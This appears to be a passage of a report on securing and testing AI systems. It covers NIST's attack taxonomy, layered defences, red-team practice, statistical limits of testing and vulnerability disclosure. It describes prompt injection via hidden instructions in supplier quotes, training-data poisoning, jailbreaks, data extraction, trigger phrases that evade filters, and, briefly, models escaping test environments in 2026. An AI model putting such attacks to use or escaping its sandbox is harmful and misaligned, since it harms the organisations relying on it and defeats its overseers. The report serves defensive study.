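Listing all four properties is better than listing only three. The usual three, confidentiality, integrity and availability, can completely miss unauthorised uses. Replacing availability with governance would draw attention to those uses, and some availability failures, such as the blocked quotes, would still count as integrity failures. But the list would then leave out plain overload, because an answer can be correct, private and properly authorised and still arrive a day late.

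### How NIST classifies attacks

The March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the last before the November 2026 draft, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals of disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy largely match the familiar security properties. For generative models, NIST adds misuse, which means getting a model to produce material that its developers tried to prevent.

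The extra detail helps a defender. The planted emails and the quote with hidden instructions both damage the purchasing assistant's integrity, so a list of properties groups them together, while NIST's classification places them far apart. The planted emails act during training, so the supplier had to get them into the archive before the company fine-tuned its model. The hidden instructions act while the system is in use and require only the assistant's email address. The company has to examine its archive to deal with the planted emails, and limit what the assistant may do to deal with the hidden instructions.

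A classification of attacks leaves out the nonexistent gasket maker, the two assistants that thanked each other all night and the bankruptcy predictions, because no attacker caused them. The manufacturer would need another way to find such failures. Misuse is a useful addition to the usual three properties. If an employee has the purchasing assistant write convincing fake invoices to send to other firms, those firms are the victims, while the manufacturer's own data stays private, correct and available. To prevent this, the company needs rules about who may use the assistant and for what, and someone to check that people follow them.

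## What does the series recommend, and who has taken it up?

No copy of Scherlis's posts was available for this report, so it cannot describe his own recommendations. Government agencies, academic researchers and his colleagues at the SEI have published advice on the same problems. Much of it concerns how to build and test a system when nobody can fully repair the model inside it.

### Building around a model that will sometimes fail

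Many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI have no known fix, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper led by SEI researchers. Researchers have worked on adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade without finding a fix. Conventional computing has a few such problems too. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers cope by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and putting several layers of protection around the weak part.

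Sinha and colleagues want designers to treat AI models the same way and never to rely on a model being perfectly secure. The pump manufacturer from the previous section could add an ordinary program that reads each email its purchasing assistant tries to send and blocks any that contains another supplier's price. This would often protect confidentiality even after a successful prompt injection, although a price spelled out in words might get past a simple check. It would not stop a dishonest recommendation to the buyer, because the assistant is supposed to produce recommendations.

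Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three filters each stop 90% of malicious emails and fail independently, one malicious email in 1,000 gets through. But if all three are language models trained on similar data, a wording that gets past one will often get past the others, and together they may stop little more than 90%.

The SEI's blog has also covered methods for finding failures that involve no attacker. One is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts list the losses that matter and work out which actions, taken or omitted, could lead to them. An analyst studying the purchasing assistant would ask what happens if it replies when no reply is needed, and might foresee the night of thank-you messages. The method can't cover losses the team didn't think of, and it gives no estimate of how often a hazard will occur.

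Another is Portend, an open-source toolset that simulates data drift, the growing difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It then identifies measurements that would reveal the drift. If suppliers gradually changed the format of their quotes, the manufacturer could use such a measurement to detect the change before the assistant began misreading the quotes. A single hostile email would barely change the measurement, so the company would still need other defences against prompt injection.

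### Where AI risk goes beyond cyber risk

Attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or the software around it. Sinha and colleagues give this as the main reason to study the two together. They add that individually secure components can be insecure in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls between them. Researchers still often study models and the surrounding software separately. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), for example, covers the risks of developing and deploying AI systems, which it distinguishes from the widely studied attacks that exploit a model's algorithms.

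Sinha and colleagues also describe risks outside the usual concerns of cybersecurity, which are mostly about harm to the organisation that owns a system. A chatbot may damage a user's mental health even if every server is secure, and Sinha and colleagues advise teams that test for such harm to bring in psychologists. A model might also act against its developers' intentions, which would make the software itself the adversary; the nearest precedent in security is the disloyal employee. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues thought such systems appeared to pose very little risk. The models that escaped from their test environments in 2026 give testers a stronger reason to plan for the possibility, even if poor isolation was partly to blame.

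### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

CISA wants evaluators of AI to build on more than four decades of software testing. In its post on red teaming, it answers three common claims that AI is different.

The first claim is that AI needs safety testing as well as security testing. CISA replies that other software does too, and cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, the kind of timing error that Scherlis's work on safe concurrency addresses. The second claim is that AI must prove reliable in unfamiliar situations. CISA points out that braking software in cars already has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.

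The third claim is that AI is unpredictable. CISA notes that in 2021 an attacker could take total control of a machine running the web server NGINX by changing one or a few bytes of network input. CISA goes too far when it also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide a given question about the behaviour of every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they write some critical programs to make such proofs possible.

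CISA concludes that AI requires some adaptation but no drastically different approach. This is convincing for planning tests. SERC's *Tailorable Risk Informed AI Test Evaluation Strategy* (2025) likewise lists much that carries over from traditional systems, including testing both the parts and the assembled whole, choosing metrics from the system's requirements, and involving experts in the field where people will use it. CISA's examples are less helpful on what to do after a test fails, since programmers could correct the NGINX flaw in the code.

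### How much a clean test can establish

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. In a hypothetical evaluation, a model passes 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the kinds of request its users make. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they estimate it by dividing 3 by the number of tests.

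At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% allows about 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluators would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluators wrote only 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times. If the model tends to get every version of a question right or every version wrong, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound rises to about 3%.

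Above all, the bound holds only if real requests resemble the tests, and an attacker can send requests that don't. Suppose the model always fails when a request contains an odd phrase that appears in one in 10 million ordinary requests. The 3,000 tests have about a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, and at a million uses a day, ordinary users would trigger the failure about once every ten days. An attacker who discovers the phrase can trigger it with every request.

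Organisations under pressure may skip tests they are able to run. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that competition with China could cause the military to do too little test and evaluation. Forces would then discover on the battlefield, while an adversary was trying to counter them, that their systems don't work as intended. Better testing tools won't prevent this unless someone has the authority to hold a system back.

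### Two kinds of red team

Because random tests reveal so little about attackers, organisations also use red teams, which simulate an adversary's attacks so that defenders can prepare. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber red-team papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI red-team papers did, but none reported planning the engagement with the system's owner, scanning the system or exploiting its conventional software. The two sets of papers differ greatly, although published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because many security teams keep their results private.

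Sinha and colleagues therefore propose treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Cyber red teams would gain people who understand models, and AI red teams would adopt a more realistic picture of attackers, including their goals and resources. For example, some researchers who study jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to break its safety rules) never ask whether the attacker could have found the same material through a web search.

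AI red teams would also agree on rules of engagement before starting. For the purchasing assistant, the rules might let testers send hostile quotes but not place real orders, and specify who must fix the problems they find. The rules would also give testers legal protection. Sinha and colleagues report that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith researchers in this way.

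CISA takes a similar position but defines AI red teaming differently. It describes the practice as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which could include a routine accuracy test, while Sinha and colleagues regard imitating an adversary as the defining feature. The difference matters to a customer who reads that a product has "passed red teaming". The National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force also favoured a combined approach, in which testers add attacks on the AI component to their usual cybersecurity tests.

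Other specialists object that AI is fundamentally different. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that making AI red teaming part of cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on it while the technology is changing fast. They reply that attackers ignore the boundary between the two, which is a good argument for testing the whole system together. But it doesn't settle who should run the tests, or whether the same team can judge both a server's configuration and a chatbot's effect on a distressed teenager.

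Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) describes a report from the Def Con security conference, produced with the University of Chicago, in which hackers dismissed red teaming as "BS". They said AI vulnerabilities would remain a serious risk without a fundamental overhaul of security practices. A red team can prove that an attack works, but if it finds nothing, the owner can't calculate a failure rate from the result, because the team didn't choose its attacks at random and a cleverer team might have succeeded.

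### Vulnerability disclosure under strain

Once a red team or an outside researcher finds a flaw, someone has to tell the people who can act on it. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) say the customs that software security has developed over 40 years have often shortened the time between discovery and repair, but argue that these customs must adapt to machine learning. CERT was already receiving AI reports when its head spoke to Federal News Network. The reports covered attacks on data supply chains and on algorithms, and scans by people trying to learn about models' architectures. All of them were under embargo then, so outsiders could not judge how well CERT and the companies handled them.

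*Position*, whose authors include researchers from IBM and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that applying the existing methods to AI is "doomed to fail". An ordinary report identifies a flaw in a product, but nearly every model is already known to be open to some attack, so it is more useful to report which weaknesses attackers are exploiting. Each hostile input could count as a separate incident, which might overwhelm a process designed for careful work on a few cases. Companies also keep their models and data secret, which makes it hard for others to reproduce a problem. An embargo achieves less when no complete patch is possible.

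The paper proposes remedies for several of these problems. Organisations could pool harmful prompts and release them in batches, so that every developer can use them in the next round of training. To protect trade secrets, investigators could reproduce a flaw on a public model. For example, if a string makes a company's model repeat its private training data, they would show the same effect on a model anyone can examine. This works only if they have identified the real cause, which may be impossible. An independent body would collect the reports in machine-readable form and vouch for such reproductions. *Position* recommends such a body over a national agency, citing the 2025 scare over US government funding for the CVE catalogue.

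Sinha and colleagues recommend keeping the existing institutions but changing their procedures. They suggest recording each type of unpatchable attack as a class, as MITRE does with weaknesses, and each specific implementation as a separate vulnerability. They also suggest that embargoes could last longer and involve more parties. They describe one failure to coordinate, in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

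That case favours using existing channels, since a coordinator like CERT is meant to warn other affected companies. The volume of incidents is a better reason to create new ones, because longer embargoes would only add to the backlog. Conventional channels also focus on attacks and may miss unintended harm. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe that people report such harm through ad hoc arrangements, and propose a separate process for disclosing flaws in AI.

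In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and Dempsey recommend that governments go beyond writing standards by providing test beds or enabling security audits of models. An audit can uncover a flaw before an outsider reports it, though auditors face the same limits as other testers.

### The reception of the series

Web searches found no work that cites Scherlis's series. The SEI's later posts on STPA and Portend deal with related problems, but that is not evidence that they draw on his series.

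The SEI's records suggest a different source for its work on disclosure. In March 2024, A. Householder proposed in *CVD for AI/ML* (2024) adding AI to CERT's guide to coordinated disclosure, and wrote that any new material should extend the 2020 thought experiment by Spring and colleagues. CERT's staff then wrote a white paper on what they had learned from handling AI flaws, and Householder suggested working it into the guide. *Position* cites that white paper.
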